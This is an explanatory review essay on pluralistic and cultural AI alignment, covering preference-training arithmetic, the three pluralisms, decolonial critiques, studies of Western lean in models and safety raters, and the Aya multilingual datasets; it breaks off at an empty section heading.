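# Pluralistic and culturally grounded AI alignment as a research niche for non-Western researchers

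## What is pluralistic alignment, and why do critics call current targets Western?

AI alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values. Chatbot developers do this largely by choosing an alignment target (a set of preferences, values or written principles) and training the model until its answers fit. People disagree about many of the things they ask chatbots, so whoever picks the target also decides whose view counts. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of the field that tries to make AI serve people with differing values instead of fitting it to one averaged preference. Cultural alignment is narrower and refers to how closely a model's answers match the values or practices of a given society. Researchers in Asia, Africa and Latin America have taken up both ideas and often complain that current targets are Western. However, the paper that defined the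 terms and several of the best-known critiques come from US institutions.

### How preference training works

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, using trillions of words. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it may follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, preference training, a rater (a person paid or recruited to judge outputs) sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one.

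In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many of these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model.

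An example shows how this affects a minority. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The two scores then differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. In theory, the fully trained model multiplies its starting odds of A over B by e^(0.85/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, the factor is 7/3, so a model that started with even odds would give A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the factor is about 4,800, and the same model would almost never give B.

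The raters' own values may matter less than expected, because raters work to instructions. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, charges that the firms supplying this labour make workers project the client company's values into their judgements, under threat of losing their pay. Some developers replace the rater with an AI model that judges answers against a written list of rules, called a constitution, so the values of whoever writes the rules can also shape the model. Varshney's example is the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which at that time included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The choice of tests also reflects values, since a developer who measures only some kinds of harm will mostly fix those.

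### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the standard vocabulary. It criticises RLHF for fitting the average preference and treating variation between people as noise, as in the calculation above, and defines three alternatives. To illustrate them, x is a question on which societies differ, such as whether a grown child should live with ageing parents, M is the model, and y is a possible answer.

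Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a query x, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output M(x) = W(x), meaning that it gives every reasonable answer and no others. On the parents question, a single reply would explain that many people regard living together as a duty, that others prefer to live close by and help, that some parents would rather keep their own household, and that health and money often determine the choice.

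Steerable pluralism adds a second input, an attribute a, which can be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. The conditioned model M(x, a) must answer in a way that faithfully reflects a. A user who asks for a traditional Confucian view should get the case for living together, argued from filial duty, without a closing paragraph on personal boundaries. If the user instead asks for the view of someone who values self-reliance, the model should make a different case equally well.

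Under distributional pluralism, a model should be as likely to give each answer as the members of a chosen population are. Suppose 60% of adults in a country would answer yes to a question, 25% no and 15% that it depends. If the model is asked that question a hundred times, it should say yes about sixty times, though any single reply may be one-sided. This is useful to a researcher piloting a survey on simulated respondents. Whether an everyday assistant should match national opinion is disputed.

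Someone still has to choose values by deciding which answers are reasonable, which attributes a user may ask for and which population is G. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe how each version can fail. A badly drawn window produces false balance, broad attributes produce stereotypes, and a model that copies a population's opinions reproduces the harmful ones in proportion. One model also may not be able to satisfy all three versions at once, because a reply that lists every position on ageing parents is not what most survey respondents would say.

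The same paper defines three types of benchmark, or standard test. A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each goal, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so that trade-offs between them are visible. A trade-off steerable benchmark measures whether a single model can shift between weightings of those goals on request. A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each member of a chosen panel separately and combines their ratings using an explicit rule, called a welfare function.

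That rule can decide the outcome. Suppose three jurors rate one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. A rule that takes the average picks the first (6.3 against 6), while a rule based on the worst-off juror's rating picks the second (6 against 1). Sorensen and colleagues give a family of functions with one parameter, α. The function equals the average at α = 0 and approaches the worst-off juror's rating as α goes to infinity. This doesn't settle which α to choose, but it makes the choice explicit so that people can debate it.

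### Does alignment narrow a model's answers?

Sorensen and colleagues also claimed that standard alignment reduces distributional pluralism. They reasoned that pre-training pushes a model to give each answer about as often as it occurs in the training text, while preference training does not. To test the claim, they gave multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys to base models and their aligned versions, then compared each model's distribution of answers with a country's. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 before alignment to 0.51 after it for Google's Gemma 7B, and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Meta's Llama 2 13B. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the team could not confirm that the two versions were the same model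 before and after alignment.

Gemma's distance from American respondents rose almost as much, from 0.36 to 0.52, and Llama 2 13B moved slightly further from the Americans than from the Japanese, so these results aren't evidence of a Western lean. The aligned models' answers had become less varied, which made them a poor match for any country whose people disagree.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, gave a more positive account of the change. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 7B before and after alignment, drew five answers to each, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side. The aligned model presented both sides far more often, in answers about eleven times as long, and its five answers to a question were more alike. On a smaller set of open-ended questions, the content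 that appeared only in the base model's answers tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment moves diversity from across answers to within each answer, a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

Both papers find that distributional pluralism falls after alignment, but they disagree about whether anything valuable is lost. Sorensen and colleagues used multiple-choice surveys, which leave no room for a reply that sets out both sides, so they could not have detected the gain that Lake and colleagues report. The method Lake and colleagues used has a limitation that matters more here, because it can only show whether alignment removes something the base model contained, and they note that base models may lack cross-cultural perspectives from the start. They also worked only in English, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and did not examine the survey-type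 diversity that Sorensen and colleagues measured. The models in both papers are long out of date, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but the arithmetic of averaged preferences still applies wherever developers train on them. Some researchers now aim for Overton pluralism directly, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

### Western targets as a question of fairness

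Critics who call alignment targets Western make two complaints that need different evidence. The first is about fairness, since a model could do exactly what its developer intended and still impose that developer's morals on a user in Harare. The second is that alignment doesn't work, since a model could fail to do what anyone intended because its builders had a poor theory of values or a poor grasp of the user's language.

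Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM Research in the US who grew up as an American Hindu, makes the fullest version of the fairness argument. It rests on coloniality, the domination that outlasts formal colonial rule, including domination over what counts as knowledge. Varshney sees coloniality in three aspects of alignment. Companies sell access to closed models that customers cannot freely retrain, so customers must accept the seller's idea of right and wrong. The companies start from Western ethical theories about which actions are universally right, which leaves little room for duties that depend on context. Their methods also need explicit instructions, which excludes moral traditions taught through stories, dance or sculpture.

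Varshney's alternative is the Hindu concept of viśeṣa-dharma, right conduct that depends on a person's situation. A soldier who believes in non-violence may still kill enemies in battle, and a doctor who believes in truthfulness may still lie to spare a patient a shock. For AI, this means developers can retune models to their users' norms at a cost the communities concerned can bear. The values come from those communities and take forms other than commandments.

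The point about closed models seems the strongest of the three, because whoever controls the training decides the model's values, and showing this requires no theory of Western thought. The point about philosophy is weaker. Varshney concedes in a footnote that some Western philosophers reject universal rules and some colonised traditions seek them. Varshney also admits that the paper's picture of Hinduism is idyllic, that critics point to the oppression of Dalits, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments against Muslims. Varshney responds to the worry that freely adjustable models are dangerous by arguing that the added risk is negligible and that such warnings are paternalistic. The claim that the risk is negligible is an empirical one about the models of 2023 and 2024, and it needs new evidence for each stronger generation.

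African philosophers have drawn on Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which a person becomes a person through relations with others, in their arguments about AI. In *Colonialismo*, De Mauro (2026) quotes Fainos Mangena, a professor of philosophy at the University of Zimbabwe, who imagines a resident of Harare asking an AI system for advice about life. In this example, the advice reflects the values of the system's Western makers, and over the years it may shift the resident's conduct towards values the resident does not share. In an interview reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi reasons from Ubuntu that seeking fairness and consensus will slow the building of AI, and accepts the delay. Abeba Birhane's relational ethics also centres on relationships, although Varshney thinks relational approaches have not yet overturned the assumption that there is one universal morality.

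Mhlambi's remark is more concrete than much of this literature. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that writers credit Ubuntu with care, solidarity and harmony without showing how it would change a decision or improve on existing ideas such as fairness and responsibility. The criticism is fair, because an engineer training a model on Ubuntu would need to know which of two answers to mark as better, and general praise for solidarity rarely settles that.

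In Mexico, AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) draws on the work of Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil and on Indigenous digital activism to defend a collective right to decide whether a language enters an AI model at all, and on what terms. None of the three pluralisms can accommodate this demand. Sorensen and colleagues ask how a model should represent a population, and better calibration does not address a community's objection to being included in the first place.

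Zhang and Lu (2026) share the decolonial premise, but in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* they object to treating "Global South users" as a stable unit with a preference profile. A well-paid technology worker in a big city and a content moderator in insecure work may live in the same country but have very different dealings with AI. Zhang, of a Beijing high school, and Lu, of Zhejiang University, are partly criticizing a 2026 paper by Leyva and colleagues that draws on Latin American logic. They would give more say to the people most exposed to harm from AI, such as the Kenyan contractors who reviewed disturbing content for less than $2 an hour. They offer this more as a critical lens than as a design, and they don't say how to measure exposure. But their objection to fixed groups applies directly to steerable pluralism, where a whole country can become a single value of the attribute *a*.

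### Western targets as a reason for alignment to fail

The simplest argument that alignment itself suffers is that models may be less safe in languages other than English. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) points out that safety work concentrates on English, which can leave flaws in other languages that nobody has looked for. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests wants it to refuse them in every language, so such a gap is a failure by the developer's own standard. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning* also calls the language gap an alignment failure, but because the communities concerned never defined the purpose of these systems, which is the fairness complaint again.

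Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues argued in 2021, from interviews about AI in India, that conventional work on algorithmic fairness takes its social groups, values and methods from the West. An audit that checks for bias by race will not find bias by caste. Such an audit is unfair to the people it misses and also misleads the developer who relies on it.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the philosophical version of the argument in a 2020 talk. Zhi-Xuan claimed that alignment researchers draw on a narrow part of philosophy. They tend to picture people as driven by rewards, equate rationality with maximising expected value, and judge actions by their outcomes. On one reading of Confucian ethics, shared norms and rituals come before individual wants and shape them. If so, a system that begins by collecting and balancing individual preferences starts in the wrong place. Many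 people would be answering the parents question as sons and daughters rather than expressing private tastes.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) developed part of this into a systematic case against using preferences as the target. They argue that preferences leave out the content of values, and that a single utility scale may be unable to rank values that have no common measure. They would instead align a system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake has negotiated. Little of this argument depends on the assumptions being Western. In the talk, Zhi-Xuan found a very similar view of norms in the work of the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. The argument shows that the foundations are narrow, and non-Western philosophy is one of several places to look for broader ones.

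Other alignment researchers raised two objections to the talk. One was that alignment does not require anyone to define the good. On this view, the technical job is to find a general method for making an AI system pursue a task in the way its user meant, and markets, regulation and public pressure can then settle what people use such systems for. This avoids most of the philosophical trouble. Zhi-Xuan replied that a machine able to interpret a task with common sense also needs common social and moral sense, which may be about as hard to achieve as defining the good. The objector answered that children pick up common sense without any theory of ethics, and that a system that merely avoids extreme actions can tolerate errors that would be disastrous in one that pursues a definition of the good as hard as it can.

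That last objection probably succeeds against the most ambitious claims for philosophy, but it applies much less well to the chatbots that companies actually train, because preference training does not follow the division of labour it describes. When a user asks whether to move back in with ageing parents, there is no neutral task to interpret faithfully. The chatbot has already been trained towards one kind of answer, through a rater's choices or a constitution.

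The other objection was that old texts will not solve specific technical problems. Zhi-Xuan had suggested that Madhyamaka Buddhism, which treats every description of the world as a convention, could help with ontological shifts, where an AI system's picture of the world changes and its goal no longer fits. A critic answered that a passage can interest a human reader and still fall far short of a working design, and added that Anglo-American philosophy does no better. Zhi-Xuan had already granted much of this in the talk, acknowledging that a theory of when and how a system should change its concepts was still missing. So the traditions may suggest hypotheses that someone then has to build and test.

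The most recent argument is about the meanings of words. In October 2026, Çimendereli, Contesi and Mizumoto (2026), philosophers working in the US, Italy and Japan, began collecting signatures for the *Cagliari Statement on Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI*, which opposes what they call cross-linguistic deference. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI*, the statement objects that AI models treat the English judgement as authoritative when speakers of two languages would judge a case differently. It proposes aligning models separately for each language, using rich data on how ordinary speakers use their words. The statement presents this as a matter of justice, but if it is right, the models are also inaccurate, because they give users an English concept under a local word without telling them.

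An AI agent posting as Aheng objected that data on how ordinary speakers talk measure frequency, so a model that follows them defers to the majority within each language, at the expense of dialects and minority usage. Contesi replied that speakers differ in expertise, so ordinary use need not mean majority use, and that a language deserves more respect than one user's idiosyncrasies. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a dialect is not an idiosyncrasy, and someone has to choose the experts once expertise counts. The problem of the thirty raters in a hundred recurs here within a single language.

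## Do models and safety tests really lean Western?

All of these arguments assume that current models lean Western. To test this, researchers usually take their data on what people in different countries believe from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey with nationally representative samples in many countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used answers to ten of its questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which put tolerance and individual choice first. Western Europe and North America lie towards the secular and self-expression ends, and many South Asian and African societies lie towards the opposite ends. Researchers can place a model on the same map by asking it the same ten questions.

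### Indian models and Indian opinion

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models built for India match Indian opinion and custom better than global models do. The team, from Cornell University and Microsoft Research in Bengaluru, compared six Indian models with six global ones, all released between 2023 and 2025. The four tasks were the ten map questions, 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, a quiz about customs, and judgements of etiquette.

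For the opinion questions, the team compared each model's spread of answers with each country's. Similarity (Sim) is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so identical distributions score 1. The normalized cultural alignment differential is

nCAD = (Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)) / (1 − Sim(India, US))

The numerator is positive when the model is closer to India. The denominator is the distance between the two countries, which is the largest value the numerator can reach, so the score runs from −1, for a model that answers exactly as Americans do, to +1, for one that answers exactly as Indians do. In an invented example, the model's similarity is 0.55 to India and 0.64 to the US, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.60. nCAD is then −0.09/0.40, or about −0.22, which means the model leans towards the US by a little over a fifth of the maximum.

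Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models in the study, leaned 22% towards the US, more than the Mistral model it was built from. No model leaned significantly towards India under default prompting. Asking the questions in Hindi, or telling the model to answer as an average person in India, moved the Indian models' scores by 0.06 or less on average. GPT-4o was left out of this task because the method needs access to a model's internal probabilities.

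nCAD gives the direction of a lean but not how close the model is to anyone. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer is a poor match for both countries, and it will seem to favor whichever one has more people giving that answer. Some of the American tilt may therefore be the narrowing of answers that Sorensen and colleagues measured.

On the values map, the average US respondent was closer to India than any of the Indian models was under default prompting. Sarvam-M came closer under some other prompts, but the Mistral model was closer still, so the Indian training probably doesn't explain the improvement.

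Every model also scored higher on American customs than on Indian ones, but this is weak evidence because the two sets contain different questions and the Indian set may be harder. Comparing Sarvam-M, an Indian model, with Mistral, the model it was built from, avoids this problem. Sarvam-M answered 79% of the Indian customs questions correctly, against 81% for Mistral. On Indian etiquette, with only the country named, it scored 35% against Mistral's 61%. For example, Sarvam-M answered that passing the salt with the left hand at an Indian dinner was acceptable, while Mistral correctly answered that it was not. The Indian etiquette set had only 29 questions, but a 26-point drop is hard to dismiss.

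Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indian participants write short texts, including essays about a favorite food, festival and public figure. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, an Indian model. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. One participant who chose Indian Independence Day received a suggestion about a barbecue. Specifying in the system prompt that the user was Indian made all the first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions still read like tourist brochures ("spices that tell a story"). Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o (similarity scores of 0.575 and 0.559).

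### How much depends on the way of asking

Survey tests assume that a model has fairly stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) at MIT tested that assumption on five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model 180 opinion questions, changing only whether the options ran from most to least or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or the words of the option. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

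They also objected that a few cultural dimensions are a poor guide to the rest. When they grouped countries by one or two of six dimensions, the groups matched those from all six hardly better than chance, and this was true of human data as well. They further objected that models imitate nationalities badly. When a standard prompt asked for a given country's view, models' answers were on average about six times as far from human answers as the answers of people from different countries were from one another. An optimized prompt reduced this to about twice.

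Khan and colleagues also showed that a test's format can make a model appear to have a preference. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but its answers produced a ranking of nations when Khan and colleagues removed that option.

The Indian study addresses part of this criticism. The team presented the options for the opinion questions in up to 24 orders and averaged the results to control for order effects. They also used ten system prompts for the map, and four tasks plus a writing study instead of one questionnaire. But they didn't vary whether models replied in numbers or words, and they forced answers by telling models not to abstain on the map questions and by counting only the probabilities of the listed options on the opinion questions.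 They also picked questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, so the 22% describes divisive topics, not Indian opinion in general. The two papers agree that prompts help little with steering.

I would expect pure instability to scatter models in every direction, and that isn't what happened.

Nearly all the models leaned towards American answers. The test format could explain this only if it pushed them all in that direction. Forcing models to choose an answer might do so, if they then fall back on whatever their developers trained them to treat as safe.

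*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) helps distinguish a Western lean from measurement noise. In May and July 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models, most of them small or old, the ten map questions in English. Two models, including AceGPT, which was built for Arabic speakers, refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three Chinese Qwen models, all landed in the self-expression half. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise reports that US values persist in Chinese models.

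The models' exact positions on the map were much less certain. A friendlier or more combative system prompt moved one model by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise in each model's answers, from random sampling and rewording, with the spread between models. The noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 cases (42%). This undermines claims that one model is more Western than another, but it does little to weaken the claim that they all lean the same way, because noise more easily exceeds the spread when models cluster together.

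Another response is to stop using multiple choice. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) found that models matched cultures better when they could answer freely, so forced-choice tests may overstate the gap. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a replacement called DOVE. It compares essays, blogs and articles by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the US with texts that models write on the same topics. A language model picks out the values each text expresses and sorts them into a common list. The score depends on how much the model's mix of values would have to shift to match the human mix.

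Lee and colleagues tested whether DOVE measures anything useful by comparing 12 models' scores with their success at detecting content that is harmful in a given culture. The average correlation was 0.32 for DOVE, 0.16 for the WVS and −0.13 for GlobalOpinionQA, the collection from which the Indian study took its 94 questions. DOVE did best of the three, but its correlation is still weak, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation between models. The method also relies on a language model to recognize values.

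Sameness is also a problem when models answer in their own words. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people from 14 language and culture pairs for the moral of a story. GPT-4o and Gemini gave morals that resembled the human ones, and human judges preferred the models' morals, but these varied much less across languages than the human ones did.

### Newer models and personal advice

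Few of these tests include a model released in 2026, and none covers the flagship models of late 2026. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) comes closest, with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, asked the models for advice on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a parent's opposition to a career, for users in ten countries. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the WVS answers from the user's country. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, so the lean had not disappeared by spring 2026.

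The direction of the gap is more believable than its size, because ratings of advice and rescaled survey averages are in different units and the two judges agreed only moderately (r = 0.575). The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85) and reversed for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata attributes the reversal to outdated stereotypes of Japan. However, Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so advice that barely changed from country to country could produce the same pattern.

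In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (2026), Pourdavood, also an independent researcher, asks whether a written constitution makes the Western lean worse. Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ most. Its answers correlated best with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, while the US ranked only 14th. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which compared other models with 20 countries, found that the US was the best match by a wide margin. "Western" evidently covers several different profiles.

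The study is fairly sound as a description of that model. Pourdavood repeated each question five times, got nearly the same profile from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and published the data. Removing the system prompt produced many more refusals but hardly changed the remaining answers. Pourdavood's headline finding of "beyond-human extremity" is weaker, because it compares one respondent with national averages. Claude's answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries' averages on 31 of 47 questions. For example, Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02, but a country can only average 9.02 if many of its people also answer 10.

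The study also can't show that the constitution is responsible, as Pourdavood acknowledges, because it includes no model trained without one. A second part of the study found that advice changed almost not at all when users said which country they were writing from. Jeripity Venkata found that naming a country did make advice more collectivist, though partly by comparison with a baseline that covered only the US. So it is unclear how much a user's stated country changes Claude's advice.

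### Who decides what counts as unsafe

Safety tests depend on raters, and a test can lean Western because of who they are. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and their demographics, such as age and gender. Only 8 of 1,062 candidate records qualified, so for most safety data, nobody outside the team that collected it can check whether the raters' backgrounds affected the labels.

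Saakyan, of Columbia University, and two colleagues at Google DeepMind used the eight datasets to test whether culture still matters after accounting for raters' demographics. They sorted countries into the cultural zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map and fitted a statistical model that allows for how strict each rater is and how offensive each item is. Adding the zone improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, but the improvement was small. On average, the zone explained under 5% of the remaining differences between raters, and most of the disagreement was between individuals.

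A small average effect can still matter for particular items. The team divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that only one quadrant would call unsafe. For each quadrant, they estimated H, the probability that a majority of its people would call the item unsafe. They multiplied H for one quadrant by (1 − H) for each of the others, and counted the item as culturally sensitive if the product was above 0.5.

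For example, none of 8 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but all 5 from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Starting from no assumption about either group, H is about 0.002 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so the score is 0.98. A comment can also pass the threshold on much weaker evidence. If all three raters in one quadrant object and one of three in another does, the score is 0.64.

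By this measure, about 10% of all items in most of the datasets would probably get the label "safe" if the one objecting quadrant had no raters. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the figure falls to about 3%, so the problem is real but its size is uncertain.

A pool of only American raters would miss more safety objections than a pool of only Indian raters, but both would miss some. In a dataset of chatbot conversations rated by people in the US and India, 107 items were unsafe only to raters in the quadrant that contains India, and 23 only to raters in the quadrant that contains the US.

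Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could fill the gaps by playing raters from other cultures. They used two small models that they trained for the task and prompted versions of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On the dataset that covered all four quadrants, none reliably did better than simply calling everything unsafe. The trained models were somewhat better at spotting items on which cultures would disagree, which could help a team decide where to spend money on human raters. Larger models might do better at both tasks.

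### Should a model match national opinion?

Even a perfectly measured gap would not show that anyone should close it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likewise distinguishes describing the values that models reflect from prescribing the values they should have. For example, one question in the Indian study asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indian respondents, 53% called it very or somewhat good, 28% called it bad and 19% did not answer. Only 17% of Americans called it good. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", and Llama 3.1 8B put 99%. On this question, a model would improve its nCAD by rating military rule more favorably.

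There is a serious case for closing the gap. Nobody in India chose the developers whose training produced that 98%, and the figure doesn't match American opinion either, since 63% of Americans said "very bad". A company that sells a model as Indian leads people to expect it to reflect Indian views, and Agarwal and colleagues count even a neutral score as a failure for such a model. A researcher who uses the model to simulate Indian respondents will get a plainly wrong answer.

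The counterargument is that majority support for military rule is not evidence that it works well. Military rule would also govern the 28% who called it bad, and it would take away the majority's means of reversing the decision later. Pourdavood describes a universalist position, that every user should get advice based on equality and individual autonomy, and a pluralist one, that advice should take account of the user's social reality. The pluralist position does not require a model to endorse whatever most people in a country think. An assistant could explain why many Indians favor military rule, and argue their case faithfully on request, without recommending it. That would be Overton or steerable pluralism, which nCAD does not measure.

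Local opinion should count for more on questions such as whether to live with ageing parents, where the answer mostly affects the family asking. The hardest cases are in between, such as arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage, where Jeripity Venkata's test found the largest gaps between advice and local opinion. A woman in Lagos or Lucknow who asks a chatbot whether to give up her job may want advice that takes her family seriously, or she may already know what everyone around her thinks and want a different view.

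## What have researchers in Asia, Africa and Latin America built, and does it work?

A developer can hardly train a model to answer that woman well without data from people who know her situation. Most of the data for fine-tuning chatbots has been in English. The largest attempt to collect such data in other languages is Aya. It is a project of Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, but 59% of the contributions were in Asian languages and 27% in African languages.

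### Aya's volunteers and models

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project open to anyone fluent in a language, with no degree or knowledge of AI required. Volunteers signed up on a website that also worked on phones, and nearly half of them used a phone. Cohere didn't pay them but ran a public leaderboard, and volunteers known as language ambassadors led the work in particular languages.

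The volunteers wrote prompts and good answers from scratch, corrected existing pairs (including machine translations), and rated one another's corrections. A typical Malay pair consists of a question about what nasi lemak is and an explanation that it is rice cooked in coconut milk. The Telugu volunteers added as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find. One person misunderstood the format and submitted 3,684 contributions that used a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, with no question or instruction.

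2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and the finished dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. The examples are spread very unevenly, with 14,597 in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. One person wrote all the Zulu examples and another wrote all the Sindhi ones, so a model trained on either set learns one person's idea of a good answer. The Burmese group began with 35 keen volunteers and stopped when civil war broke out.

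These are examples of good answers, so they show a model how to reply in Telugu but not which of two fluent replies a Telugu speaker would prefer. To build the first Aya model, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024, *Aya Model*) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Google model on 203 million examples in 101 languages, mostly existing datasets recast as instructions. The volunteers' examples made up about 0.1% of the total. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned mT0x, a variant of the older model mT0, on the same 101 languages. The Aya model beat mT0x by 12–13% on standard tasks, and human judges in seven languages preferred its answers 75% of the time.

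Üstün and colleagues also trained the model on refusals from a stronger model that had safety instructions in its prompt. Human experts counted 78–89% fewer harmful replies to hostile prompts after this training, but the stronger model and its instructions determined what the model learned to refuse.

### Local and global harms

For a later Aya study, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Filipino, to write prompts that might draw a harmful reply, about 900 per language. The writers labelled each prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognize the harm, and "local" if recognizing it required knowledge of the culture or its history. One local prompt was a question about why the Badjao, an Indigenous group in the Philippines, should not be educated. About a third of the 7,419 prompts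 were local.

The team took 100 prompts per language in six of the languages, had a Cohere model write variations, and collected two answers to each. GPT-4 then chose the better answer. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Aya model on the preferred answers and applied DPO to the pairs. Safety data made up 15% of the mix. Harmful answers fell by about 55% on a translated test set, and the model got better at ordinary requests.

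Training on local prompts alone worked best. After it, 7.6% of answers to local prompts were harmful, compared with 10.7% after training on global prompts alone. It also did better on global prompts (8.0% against 12.2%). If this holds up, local data is useful even to developers who care only about general safety. But training on both kinds of prompts did worse than training on local prompts alone, which is hard to explain, so the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

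The weak point is that GPT-4 both picked the preferred answers and graded the results. When native speakers graded a sample, they labelled 30.5% of the trained model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 labelled 14.4% harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between the two as high, which seems generous. Even so, the share that native speakers labelled harmful was down from 56.7% before training, a relative drop of 46%.

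Newer judges have a milder form of the same problem. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic grade models' answers, then asked five models to grade the same answers. Four of the five were too lenient, by 2 to 7 percentage points on average, and all five did worse on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. The study comes from Perle AI, a company with its own network of expert graders. Only one person graded each answer, so some of the gap may be due to that person's strictness.

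### American questions in a worldwide test

Aya's researchers also examined MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people check 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject, and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, and about three-quarters of the Western questions that concerned a single country were about the United States. In one subject, Moral Scenarios, models must judge right and wrong by "moral standards in the US", so a translated version would still grade a Nigerian model by American standards.

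Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models separately on the culturally specific questions and on the rest. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, there were on average 5.7 changes in rank for the culturally specific questions and 3.4 for the others. A developer choosing a model for Swahili speakers could therefore pick the wrong one because it knows more American law. The team released a corrected test in 42 languages and labelled the two kinds of question, though 16 of the languages still rely on machine translation. Apart from Moral Scenarios and a few similar subjects, the test measures knowledge, so a model could improve on it without any change in its values.

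### Aya in 2026

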